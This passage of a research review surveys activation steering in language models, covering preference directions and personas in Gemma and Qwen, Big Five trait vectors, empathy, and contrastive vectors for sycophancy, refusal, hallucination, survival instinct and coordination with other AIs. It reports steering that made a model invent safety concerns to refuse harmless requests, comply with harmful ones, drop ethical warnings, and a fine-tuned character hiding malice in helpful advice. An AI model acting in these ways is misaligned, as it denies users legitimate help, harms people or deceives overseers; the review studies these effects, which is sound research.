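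A probe could do well on this test just by recognising topics, since Gemma likes mathematics and avoids harmful requests. Gilg and colleagues therefore changed the model's preferences while keeping the tasks fixed. For example, they told the model that it adored or hated cheese. On tasks about the named subject, the change in the probe's score correlated with the change in the model's choices at about 0.95. The correlation was 0.86 when the subject appeared in an unrelated kind of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography to add or remove an interest. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 comparisons. So the direction follows what the model currently favours, at least when a prompt sets the preference.

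### Near-total control of the choice

The researchers put two tasks in one prompt, then added the direction to the tokens of one task (the steered task) and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, at layer 23 of Gemma's 62. The steering coefficient is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of an activation. At −0.06, the model chose the steered task about 1% of the time, and at +0.06 about 99%, counting only the trials in which it made a choice. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The result held even when one task was harmful and the other benign.

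Steering only one of the tasks had about half as much effect. When both tasks were benign, subtracting the direction from one task could stop the model from choosing that task, but adding the direction made the model only slightly more likely to choose it. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model already rates most ordinary tasks highly, which leaves little room to raise those ratings.

These effects are far larger than in the earlier report, where steering shifted choices by only about 17 percentage points, even though the model was already undecided about the pairs. The layer probably explains much of the difference. The earlier probe came from layer 31, but in the later experiments steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, while prediction was best at layer 32. Truthfulness and sentiment also had different best layers for prediction and steering.

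The preference direction can control the model's choices, but the model doesn't need it to make them. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from the activations, 98 to 99% of the choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed between 4 and 25% of them, which is odd because a random direction should carry very little of what the model uses. Gilg and colleagues tentatively suggest that the choice depends on many other directions, and that removing a random direction disturbs some of them.

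### One direction for six personas

The researchers then gave Gemma a paragraph describing a character and steered the model with the direction they had learned from the default Assistant, the persona a chat model has when the prompt doesn't assign one. They used six characters: a mathematician, a strategist who wants influence, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and a sadist that the paper calls "evil". On average, the share of trials in which the model chose the steered task rose from about 5% to 95%. The increase ranged from 81 to 96 percentage points across characters.

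Prediction transferred less well. When applied to activations from the evil persona, the Assistant's probe predicted that persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.24, even though the two personas' utilities correlated at −0.15. The probe's predictions therefore reflected more than the Assistant's preferences, but the correlation is weak. It may also be fragile, since the earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 for a sadist persona with the same name.

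In a further test of what the direction represents, Gilg and colleagues wrote replies that fulfilled either a harmful request or a benign one on the same topic, and applied the probe to the end of each reply. Harmful replies scored 4.52 lower than benign ones under the default Assistant, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. A probe fitted to a separate text-embedding model, which represents the content of the conversation but not Gemma's activations, still scored harmful replies lower under the evil persona. The reversal appeared only in Gemma, at the end of the reply. The gap shrank without changing sign at the end of the user's request in Gemma, and throughout in Qwen.

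If the direction represents what the current character favours, its effect on a conversation should depend on which character the model is playing. It should not add a fixed trait such as cruelty or kindness.

### What changed in conversation

For free conversation, Gilg and colleagues used a probe from layer 25 instead of layer 23, and they no longer had two tasks to steer in opposite directions. This makes it a looser test of transfer than one in which only the prompts change. A judge model rated how evil the replies were and how much they sounded like the Assistant, with no information about the steering.

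Steering along the preference direction with a coefficient of +0.03 raised the evil persona's average evilness rating from 3.14 to 4.9 on questions that invite self-reflection. Negative steering moved its replies toward the Assistant's usual voice. Steering the default Assistant along the same direction left its evilness rating at 1.02, the bottom of the scale, at every coefficient.

The Assistant did change in other ways. With the direction subtracted, it refused harmless requests and invented safety concerns to justify this. With the direction added, it asserted its own preferences and turned down work as beneath it. Asked to rate its willingness from 1 to 10, it gave 0 at one extreme and 12 at the other. Both ratings come from a small set of example replies and are not measurements. The contrarian's more contrarian replies are also examples.

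| Finding in Gemma's open conversation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The evil persona becomes more evil | Judge's ratings, from 3.14 to 4.9 |
| The default Assistant does not become evil | Judge's ratings, 1.02 throughout |
| The contrarian becomes more contrarian | Example transcripts |
| The Assistant's stance shifts from anxious refusal to disdain | Example transcripts |
| The Assistant's stated willingness rises from 0 to 12 | Example transcripts |

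Even the measured increase in evilness can be interpreted in two ways. When asked what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered evil persona refused to play a sadist and praised empathy, while the steered one praised a stylish betrayal. The researchers had picked such questions because they contain nothing to refuse, but in this example the model refused the role itself. An average evilness score of 3.14 could come from moderately evil replies or from a mix of very evil replies and refusals. If it came from a mix, steering would mainly stop the model from breaking character.

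The choice results are probabilities and the conversation results are ratings, so no retention ratio can be calculated. The earlier report also tested open questions such as "how do you feel?" and found no strong effect in a small sample. Its steering had only a weak effect on choices too, so this result is little evidence against the later findings.

The preference direction's dependence on context is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to control a persona. The direction is closer to a control for how fully the model commits to its current character, although the only measurements of this are from the evil persona. A vector for evilness should instead make any character more evil by roughly the same amount. Context also matters in the Big Five experiments, where personality cues in the prompt can cancel the steering.

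### Side effects

Adding the preference direction also made Gemma comply with many harmful requests that it otherwise refused, and compliance increased more under the evil persona than under the Assistant. Subtracting it made the model refuse some ordinary requests. Steering could suppress the model's warnings about real ethical problems in a prompt, or make it warn about problems that didn't exist. Refusals changed at about the same steering strengths as the persona did, so it isn't clear that weaker steering could change the persona without also changing refusals.

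Stronger steering made replies less coherent. The judge rated at most 4% of open-ended replies incoherent at coefficients up to 0.05, but 11% at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10. When the model was choosing between two tasks, about 90% of its replies were still coherent at 0.10. A coefficient that leaves most replies coherent in the narrow task can therefore make open conversation incoherent. The side-effect benchmarks discussed later test for this kind of damage more systematically.

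### Is the direction only obedience?

A sceptic could argue that the direction controls how closely the model follows the persona prompt. A more obedient model would be more evil when told to be evil and more contrarian when told to be contrarian, but it would not become more evil without being told to. That would explain the differences between personas without any representation of preference.

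Gilg and colleagues have good evidence that steering doesn't change the model's choices just by making it more obedient to its prompt. When they steered the evil persona toward a benign task, it chose that task, although its prompt told it to enjoy cruelty. Greater obedience to the prompt should have favoured the harmful task whichever task they steered. But they applied the steering to the tokens of one task, so it might have made the model more obedient to that passage or made the passage more prominent. They accept that they haven't ruled out every explanation of this kind.

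A commenter on the earlier report raised a similar possibility, that the direction marks text likely to be the focus of what comes next. The response was that the probe was trained on activations from single tasks, with no alternative in the prompt. The direction is therefore unlikely to represent which task wins a comparison. It could still represent whether the model will engage with a request, because the model refuses some tasks and completes others, and its utilities partly reflect that.

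Several other replies are weaker. Moving the persona prompt to an earlier turn barely reduced the steering effect, but the model could still see the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe transferred to characters that had been fine-tuned into the weights, without a persona prompt. The probe was also tested on mathematics problems about cheese, where the prompt doesn't settle which preference should win. Both results are evidence about prediction, not steering. The researchers also point out that they trained the probe without any persona prompt, but concede that this is an argument and not evidence.

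Only one argument against the sceptic comes from open conversation. The Assistant has no persona prompt, yet steering changes it strongly, and at both extremes it turns users away. Greater obedience alone would not make it disdain a user's request. This is a real problem for the sceptic, but the argument depends on example transcripts. Obedience to the persona prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the task choices, but it may still explain the more evil replies. A much better test would be to steer a persona that exists only in the weights and rate its open conversation.

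### Failures in a larger model and a fine-tuned persona

In Qwen3.5 122B, the probe predicted preferences better than in Gemma, but steering hardly worked. The largest swing in choices at a coefficient of 0.05 was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Raising the coefficient to as much as 2.0 gave swings between 0.05 and 0.17, with no steady increase. The pilot used ten pairs of tasks and six layers, so it can't rule out a moderate effect, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been obvious.

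Gilg and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible. Qwen3.5 122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, and adding a single direction often works less well in such models. The choice of direction could also be the cause. The penalty λ in a ridge probe works much like the λ in Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions, where the value that predicted best was not the one that steered best. Gilg and colleagues chose their penalty for accurate prediction, so a larger one would be worth trying before concluding that the architecture is responsible.

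In Qwen, probes also failed to transfer between the Assistant and a persona trained into the weights. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,485 examples to produce a sadist, which picked the harmful task 78% of the time. The Assistant probe's predictions correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist probe's predictions correlated at +0.05 with the Assistant's. Each probe did well on its own persona, with correlations of 0.71 for the sadist and 0.94 for the Assistant. Correlations between prompted personas were typically 0.4 to 0.7.

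The Llama results were more favourable. The original model's probe predicted the preferences of all eleven fine-tuned characters better than the original model's own utilities did. For a character trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice, the correlation was 0.25 for the probe and −0.14 for the utilities. Gilg and colleagues built their sadist only in Qwen, so it is unclear whether the model, the training recipe or the extremity of the persona caused the failure. They suggest that shared preferences across personas may be partly a feature of smaller models, which makes it risky to extend the Gemma results to large commercial systems.

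### The Valence-Assent Axis

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had already found a related direction by a different method. They asked Qwen2.5 14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option," and took the main axis of variation in the activations at the last token, at layer 28 of 48. Position along this axis had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's answer. They named it the Valence-Assent Axis because it seemed to combine how good something is (valence) with whether the model accepts a claim (assent).

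Besides changing opinions, steering along the axis made the model judge news headlines as more positive or more negative, even though the answers used different letters from those in the original task. It also shifted choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". The headline effect appeared in all eight models tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues chose the steering range so that answers to the original questions changed steadily within it. This selection partly accounts for the effect on those questions, but not for the transfer to headlines and words.

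The evidence that goodness and truth share one axis is weaker than the score correlations suggest. The researchers derived a separate truth axis from statements about alphabetical order. Scores along the two axes correlated at 0.995, but the similarity of the axes was only 0.64. For the axis derived from positive and negative words, the figures were 0.96 and 0.56. Scores can easily correlate this strongly even when the axes differ. If the true and false statements form two tight clusters whose means differ by Δ, their scores along a direction w are close to +½w·Δ and −½w·Δ. Any two directions for which w·Δ is clearly positive will then give the statements nearly the same ranking. The axes overlap far more than unrelated directions would, but they aren't the same.

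"Assent" is also a better name than "truth" for the truth axis. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the axis separated statements the model called right from those it called wrong with an AUROC of 0.999, but it separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.72.

Lu and colleagues then asked Qwen2.5 14B to write critical evaluations of 30 controversial claims, such as the claim that aliens have visited Earth, giving its reasoning before its conclusion. Steering moved both the reasoning and the conclusion from opposition to support, and it moved the conclusion about 1.7 times as much. A judge model rated the stance, and its ratings agreed closely with those of two human experts on a sample of 30. With steering at full strength, the reasoning was still sound in 67% of the replies pushed toward opposition and 37% of those pushed toward support. On factual questions, steering against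 the truth often led the model to invent false premises that fitted the wrong answer, such as that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet.

So this direction transfers from forced choice to free text, and the evidence comes from measurements rather than examples. This is a smaller step than transferring to a persona, though, because the model judges whether to support or oppose a claim in both formats. The experiment does not show that the model becomes more agreeable in conversations where no claim is at issue.

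Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested valence on its own and went the other way, from free text to choices. They built a vector from short passages describing states such as contentment and dread. A model then wrote about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and they steered it only while it dealt with one of them. With steering off, they asked which place it would continue in. In a second version, they kept the text identical and changed only the activations stored from the earlier turns. More positive steering still made five of seven models favour the steered place. Random directions and vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor, had much smaller effects.

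Gemma 3 27B was one of the two exceptions. Strong steering, positive or negative, made it avoid the steered place and also impaired its memory of the text. The preference direction that controls Gemma's task choices is therefore probably not just a vector for pleasant emotion, although the two experiments steered at different times, so the comparison isn't conclusive. In three other models, Berg and Kaiser found that steering on passages about another person's visit influenced the model's choice about as much as steering on passages about the model's own visit. Steering seems to attach value to the place described in the text, much as the preference direction attaches value to a task.

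Assent could also explain the persona results. If adding the preference direction makes Gemma accept more of what its context proposes, it would more readily accept harmful requests and instructions to be cruel. That fits the evil persona and the loss of refusals, but fits badly with an Assistant that turns down work as beneath it. Both groups derived a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, but Gilg and colleagues steered only Gemma and Qwen3.5, so the two studies don't show how the directions' effects compare in the same model. Computing both directions in Gemma and steering the same conversations with each would show how much of the persona effect is assent.

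## Big Five directions: from questionnaire answers to conversation

The Big Five is psychology's standard description of personality, which rates people from low to high on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (or its opposite, emotional stability). Psychologists usually measure these traits with questionnaires, in which people rate how well statements such as "I am the life of the party" describe them.

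This makes the Big Five convenient for testing transfer, because the questionnaire and the conversation are supposed to show the same trait. A direction that makes a model call itself the life of the party should also make it livelier in conversation. Two groups tested this within about two months of each other and got nearly opposite results.

### Trait directions from 406 fictional characters

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, needed activations labelled with personality scores. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, from Prince Hamlet to Tony Soprano, and explain every answer. They used the answers to score each character on five traits and the explanations as character descriptions. They then put each character's description in the prompt, asked ten ordinary questions (such as what the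 primary colours are) and recorded the activations at every layer.

For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score s. They then fitted s = w·a + b by least squares, where a is the averaged activation, and used the weight vector w as the trait's direction.

A close fit proves little here, because infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different totals, so there are at most 41 averaged activations per question, while w has 8,192 entries. Better evidence is that the directions cleanly separated adjectives that psychologists associate with high levels of each trait from those they associate with low levels, most clearly in the middle and late layers.

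### A forced choice that a character description overrides

For the steering test, the model picked the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. Frising and Balcells added the extraversion direction at the final input token, in all layers at once. As the coefficient rose, the model's choices shifted in steps from introverted statements to extraverted ones. Steering worked best with a direction computed from the average activation over the prompt. Directions computed from the last token alone did not steer reliably, and neither did the direction of greatest variance. At least half of the statements also appeared in the original questionnaire, so the test only shows transfer to a very similar task.

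When the prompt also described an extraverted character, the steering had no observable effect. The model picked extraverted statements at every coefficient, including those that had previously made it choose introverted ones.

Frising and Balcells suggest that natural-language instructions may dominate activation interventions. That can't be a general rule, because the preference direction of Gilg and colleagues still controlled task choices under persona prompts. A simpler explanation may be that the model could find the right answers in its prompt, since the character descriptions came from answers to a questionnaire that shares statements with the forced choice. The description may also push the activations much further than steering can while keeping the text coherent. Measuring how far the description and steering each move the activation along w would test this second explanation.

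### Open-ended answers, judged by eye

The same vectors seemed to have very little effect on free text. Frising and Balcells asked for factual answers, a reply to an unhappy customer and a story about a difficult decision, then read the outputs. Their published examples include five versions of the story, at steering coefficients from −0.5 to 0.5. The plots range from a quarrel with a friend to a choice between music and a steady job, but none of the narrators is obviously an introvert or an extravert.

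This is weak evidence that steering failed, because Frising and Balcells did not score the replies and could easily have missed a moderate shift. They acknowledge that personality may show only subtly in such answers, and that a customer-service scenario may override the steering, as a character description did.

### Vectors from contrasting answers

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported strong control of free text. They built ten vectors, one for each end of each trait, using a method designed for persona vectors (covered in a later section). For each vector, a larger model wrote 40 questions likely to bring out the trait and five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), with one prompt in each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it. Qwen2.5 7B answered half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the vector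 is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of answers.

The researchers then added each vector at layer 20 and tested it on the other 20 questions. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly the replies expressed the trait, from 0 to 100.

| Vector | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
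| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The unsteered model was already so dependable that steering could not make it more so. Steering it toward self-interest was also difficult, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. In a separate check on 200 replies, the judge's ratings had an average correlation of 0.91 with those of three human experts. But the scores measure only the trait, not how sensible the replies were at α = 2.

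On PersonalityBench, an outside test with about 90 situational questions per trait, Llama 3 8B scored 9.60 out of 10 with steering and 9.61 with fine-tuning. But a prompt describing the trait reached 9.43, so good methods score almost the same on this test. Steered Llama also scored 4.75 out of 5 for antagonism, the end of agreeableness that was hard to steer Qwen toward. If safety training caused that difficulty in Qwen, it evidently didn't have the same effect in Llama.

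### Why the results differ

| | Frising and Balcells | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.3 70B | Mainly Qwen2.5 7B |
| Data | Character descriptions with ten general questions | Answers to trait-related questions under opposed instructions |
| Vector | Regression weights | Mean difference |
| Place | Final input token, all layers | One layer, during the reply |
| Scoring of free text | Inspection | Judge model, checked against people |

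Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because anyone reading the replies would notice an increase from 45 to 85 in how outgoing a model sounds.

The way the vector was built is a stronger candidate. When there are enough data, least squares gives

w = C⁻¹c,

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations and c lists the covariance of each activation entry with the trait score. This has the same form as Fisher's discriminant, with c in place of the mean difference. Going by Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness, c might steer personality better than w.

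Direct comparisons on the Big Five show the same pattern. In *Not Neurotic Enough!*, Sheta compared steering methods in small Llama models and found that only activation addition reliably raised and lowered all five traits. Steering with probes gave partial control at best. *The Steerable Self*, which appears to describe the same experiments, reports that mean-difference vectors raised the judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer.

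*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) compared four kinds of probe vector with two kinds of mean difference in 14 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Instead of trying a few preset steering strengths, they increased the strength until the text stopped being fluent. In written answers to everyday scenarios, the mean difference beat a strong prompting method in 11 of the 14 models. An earlier study with similar vectors had found prompting better, so a narrow search over strengths can make a useful vector seem ineffective.

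The data may matter as much as the formula. Blas and colleagues took their most successful vectors from first-person statements, such as "I like to see the best in others", in reply to "Tell me about yourself." They trained the probes on activations from "Yes" and "No" answers about whether each statement fitted. The probes separated those answers perfectly in every case, but telling "Yes" from "No" may have little to do with personality.

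Probe weights have steered free text in at least one study. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes on chat text labelled high or low in each trait. Adding the weights to Llama 3 8B steadily raised or lowered the judged level of each of the three traits they plotted. However, the replies were responses to questionnaire statements and at most 20 tokens long, so they were quite different from ordinary conversation.

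Finally, where Frising and Balcells steered the model could alone explain both of their results. If they steered only the last token before the reply, as their description suggests, later tokens would feel the effect only indirectly. That may be enough to change which listed statements the model chooses, but not how it writes a long story. The choice of layer also matters. At α = 1, the average trait score across Feng and colleagues' ten vectors was 50.5 when they steered at layer 5 and 71.4 at layer 20, compared with 49.4 without steering. Steering every layer at once may make the text incoherent before the steering is strong enough at the useful layers.

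The regression weights and the single steered token seem the most likely causes, but nobody has varied them one at a time in the same model. This would be easy to do with the 406 characters. Researchers could subtract the introverts' mean activation from the extraverts', add the difference to the model's activations throughout the reply, and have a judge score the stories.

### Bold self-descriptions and cautious choices

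Steering may greatly change how a model describes itself without changing its decisions. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used nine methods to build risk-taking directions in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each direction on two questionnaires and two gambling games. The player turns over cards in one game and pumps up a balloon in the other, and in both, going further can bring a bigger reward or a loss. They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions.

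Five of the nine methods used descriptions of a personality, including two built on Big Five profiles that never mention risk. These directions changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in the games in none of 40. One of the five was a persona vector computed from the model's own replies as a "risk-seeking and bold" character, much like the vectors in *PERSONA*. Computing a vector this way therefore doesn't guarantee an effect on decisions.

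By contrast, directions computed from the model's own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but hardly affected questionnaire answers. This fits the near-total control that Gilg and colleagues obtained with a direction learned from task choices. But a direction learned in one gambling game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it did not represent a general preference for risk.

Directions from explicit instructions, such as "flip as many cards as possible", affected both the questionnaires and the games. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve superficial components, mainly cues about choosing large quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. They also combined a direction that changes behaviour with the reverse of one that changes self-report. In 69 to 89% of cases, depending on the model, this made the model report more risk-taking while taking less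 risk, or the other way round.

The games measure single decisions, not conversation, so their results don't contradict Feng and colleagues. A steered model could well talk boldly and still play cautiously. Changing only how the model talks may be enough for setting a chatbot's tone, but it would be a mistake to infer from that tone how the same model will act as an agent.

### Steering one trait moves the others

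Controlling a whole personality also requires changing one trait without changing the rest. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group as the main study on this topic, found large overlaps between the five directions. The cosine similarity was 0.68 between openness and extraversion, and −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether removing this overlap would make the traits independent. If the rows of a matrix D are the five directions, each of length one, then G = DDᵀ contains the cosines between them. The strictest of their treatments replaced D with

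D′ = G^(−1/2) D,

which makes all five directions perpendicular while treating them alike. They then steered Llama 3 8B up and down along each new direction, gave it interview-style questions, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5 on every trait. The table gives the rating with upward steering minus the rating with downward steering.

| Steered trait | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Openness |
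|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.67 | 2.78 | 2.44 | −3.11 | 2.89 |
| Conscientiousness | 2.56 | 2.89 | −1.11 | −2.00 | 1.44 |
| Extraversion | 1.25 | −0.38 | 3.00 | −2.50 | 1.88 |
| Neuroticism | −3.13 | −2.50 | −1.63 | 3.25 | −1.38 |
| Openness | 2.70 | 1.90 | 3.00 | −3.00 | 2.90 |

Steering moved the intended trait by 3.1 points on average and the other traits by 2.2. Steering openness changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than openness itself. Removing the overlap reduced the largest unintended change, averaged over the five directions, only from 3.1 to 2.9. It also reduced fluency. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 with upward steering and from 3.8 to about 2.8 with downward steering. Ministral 8B showed similar interference, and its neuroticism hardly responded to steering.

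There is a simple reason why perpendicular directions don't give independent traits. For a small push along direction dᵢ, the score sⱼ of another trait changes by roughly

Δsⱼ ≈ α dᵢ·∇sⱼ,

where ∇sⱼ is the direction in activation space that raises that score fastest. Making dᵢ perpendicular to dⱼ does nothing to make it perpendicular to ∇sⱼ.

Some interference is also expected because the traits are correlated in people. *ActTraitBench* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.44 between extraversion and neuroticism in human questionnaire answers, and 0.39 between conscientiousness and extraversion. But steering Llama toward higher conscientiousness made it less extraverted, the opposite of the human pattern, and most of the unintended changes are larger than such correlations would suggest. Blas and colleagues likewise found that steering produced correlations between traits that did not match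 a standard model of how they correlate in people.

Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering moves the model along a broader social axis. The judge may have exaggerated this effect, because a judge asked to rate neuroticism from an answer about art could easily rate a cheerful reply favorably on every trait. Human ratings would help show whether this happened. The averages in the table are also probably based on only 8 to 10 answers each, since they are all multiples of a tenth, a ninth or an eighth.

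Feng and colleagues concluded instead that the traits can be steered independently. They held the outgoing vector at α = 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2, which raised agreeableness from 85.3 to 98.4 and extraversion only from 84.2 to 86.1. However, this tests a single pair of traits, and agreeableness moved by only 13 points on a 100-point scale, whereas it moved across almost the whole scale in Bhandari and colleagues' experiment. The traits may be nearly independent only when the steering is weak.

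Hoppe and colleagues found that steering several traits at once with separately trained probes made the text collapse. To prevent this, they trained each new probe partly on activations that the earlier vectors had already shifted. This let them make Llama more extraverted, less agreeable and more neurotic at once, with little effect on the other two traits. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) extracts a direction for each combination of traits, so it does not assume that single traits can be added together.

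### Empathy: near-perfect detection, uneven steering

Detection also predicted steering poorly for empathy, a trait outside the Big Five, even though the directions were mean differences. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, defined empathy as a willingness to depart from a task to help someone in need. In one scenario, the model is collecting coins when it sees someone being harassed. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of responses, with instructions to put human wellbeing first in one response and efficiency first in the other. Cadile computed directions from 35 pairs and tested them on the other 15.

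| Model | Best detection (AUROC) | Steering success | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.00 | 65.3% | Kept in both directions |
| Phi-3 mini (3.8B) | 1.00 | 61.7% | Mostly kept in both directions |
| Dolphin Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 94.4%, toward empathy only | Lost when steered away from empathy |

Dolphin is a version of Llama trained without safety restrictions. When steered away from empathy, it produced empty replies, fragments of code or the word "move" over and over. Cadile suggests that safety training may make a model more robust to steering, but the study tested only one uncensored model, so the cause could equally be something else about Dolphin.

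These percentages may understate the gap between detection and steering. The individual success rates look like counts over steering strengths, such as seven of eight, so success probably means that a given strength moved the reply in the right direction. If so, a vector with no effect would succeed about half the time. In a scenario about suicide, both Qwen and Phi-3 scored exactly 50%. Cadile interprets this as resistance in a safety-critical situation, but a vector with no effect would also produce about that score.

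The detection test was also easy. The two sets of texts came from opposite instructions and differed in many ways, and about one in twenty random directions separated them with an AUROC of at least 0.86. Removing 41 empathy-related words did not reduce the accuracy of Phi-3's probe, so the probe did not rely only on keywords. But in a further test, every text, including the most empathic, had a negative score along Phi-3's direction. Cadile concludes that the direction may measure a lack of task focus instead of empathy. If so, adding it could make a model less focused on its task without making it more empathic.

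## Sycophancy, refusal and hallucination: from multiple choice to free answers

Cadile computed an empathy direction from texts that differed in many ways besides empathy. Contrastive activation addition reduces this problem by comparing prompts that differ in a single letter. Its vectors come from multiple-choice answers, so steering free text with them directly tests whether they transfer. Sycophancy vectors work in free text, refusal vectors work poorly, and studies disagree about hallucination vectors.

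### How one letter can carry a behaviour

Panickssery and colleagues collected between 290 and 1,000 two-option questions for each of seven behaviours. One refusal question asks how to plagiarise an essay without detection, and the options are to suggest rewording sentences (A) or to decline to help (B). The vector for each behaviour is the average difference between the activations at the two answer letters.

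The model has read both options before it reaches the letter, so the letter determines which reply it has supposedly given. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting Llama 2 continue writing after each letter. It usually justified the answer, even one it would normally disagree with.

But "A" and "B" are also different tokens, with different activations whatever the question is about. A simple model of the difference for question i is

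hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ = bᵢ + sᵢℓ,

where bᵢ is the part due to the behaviour, ℓ is the difference between reading "A" and reading "B", and sᵢ is +1 if A is the answer that shows the behaviour and −1 if B is. Averaging over the questions gives

v = b̄ + (p_A − p_B)ℓ,

where p_A and p_B are the shares of questions in which A and B show the behaviour. If the two are equally common, the letter term cancels. If A shows the behaviour in 55% of the questions, a tenth of ℓ remains, which could matter if ℓ is much longer than b̄. *Sweep Less, Steer More* describes the published question sets as balanced.

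Panickssery and colleagues could always separate the activations by answer letter in plots of the main axes of variation. They could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal this separation appeared suddenly at layer 10 of 32. Steering Llama 2 7B worked best slightly later, around layer 13.

### First results in free text

Panickssery and colleagues tested free answers by removing the options from held-out questions. For sycophancy, they wrote new questions instead. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B at steering coefficients of −1, 0 and +1. The multiple-choice score is the average probability of the target answer, and the free-text score is GPT-4's rating out of 10.

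| Behaviour | Multiple choice (−1 / 0 / +1) | Free answers (−1 / 0 / +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Myopic reward (taking a smaller reward sooner) | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
| Survival instinct | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
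| Hallucination | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Sycophancy | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Despite the name, the free-text score for survival instinct is high when the model accepts being shut down.

Panickssery and colleagues concluded that the vectors generalise to free text, but *Sweep Less, Steer More* describes the transfer in the same experiments as limited. Five of the seven behaviours followed the expected order, lowest when the vector was subtracted and highest when it was added. Coordination with other AIs rose in both cases, and refusal did not change.

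The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but none on free ones. The sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score whether the researchers added or subtracted it, but it roughly doubled the free-text score, to only 1.26 out of 10. Gao and colleagues reran the published vectors in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 and found the same split. Free-text sycophancy rose by 1.11 points (95% interval 0.57 to 1.75), while refusal changed by −0.13 (−0.54 to 0.18). Hallucination rose by 1.60.

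For sycophancy, part of the explanation may be that a model has more room to become sycophantic in free text than in multiple choice. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, unsteered Llama 3.1 8B picked the sycophantic option 86% of the time, but its free answers scored only about 0.4 for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 1.

Fine-tuning on the multiple-choice refusal questions hardly did better than steering at changing free-text refusal. Panickssery and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B until it answered every held-out refusal question as intended. Its free-text refusal score went from 4.62 to only 5.34 when they trained it to refuse, and to 4.34 when they trained it to comply. The same training on the survival questions moved the free-text score to 8.86 or 0.00, depending on the direction of training. So training on the multiple-choice refusal questions seems to have little effect on refusal in conversation.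 Refusal is easy to steer with other vectors. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a direction computed from harmful and harmless instructions controls it.

### A comparison that carried over only in part

Im and Li compared four ways of computing a steering vector in Llama 2 7B Chat and concluded that their multiple-choice findings generalise to free text. But for the free-text test, they computed new vectors from written-out answers. Their result therefore shows at most that the same way of computing vectors is best in both settings, not that a multiple-choice vector works in free text.

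The mean difference performed best in all seven multiple-choice comparisons but in only four of the seven free-text comparisons. A classifier's weights performed best in the other three. For corrigibility, the gap between positive and negative steering was 7.58 points out of 10 with the classifier and 2.28 with the mean difference. For refusal, the mean difference produced a gap of only 0.4 points, even though that direction came from written-out answers.

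### Choosing a strength under a cap on lost capability

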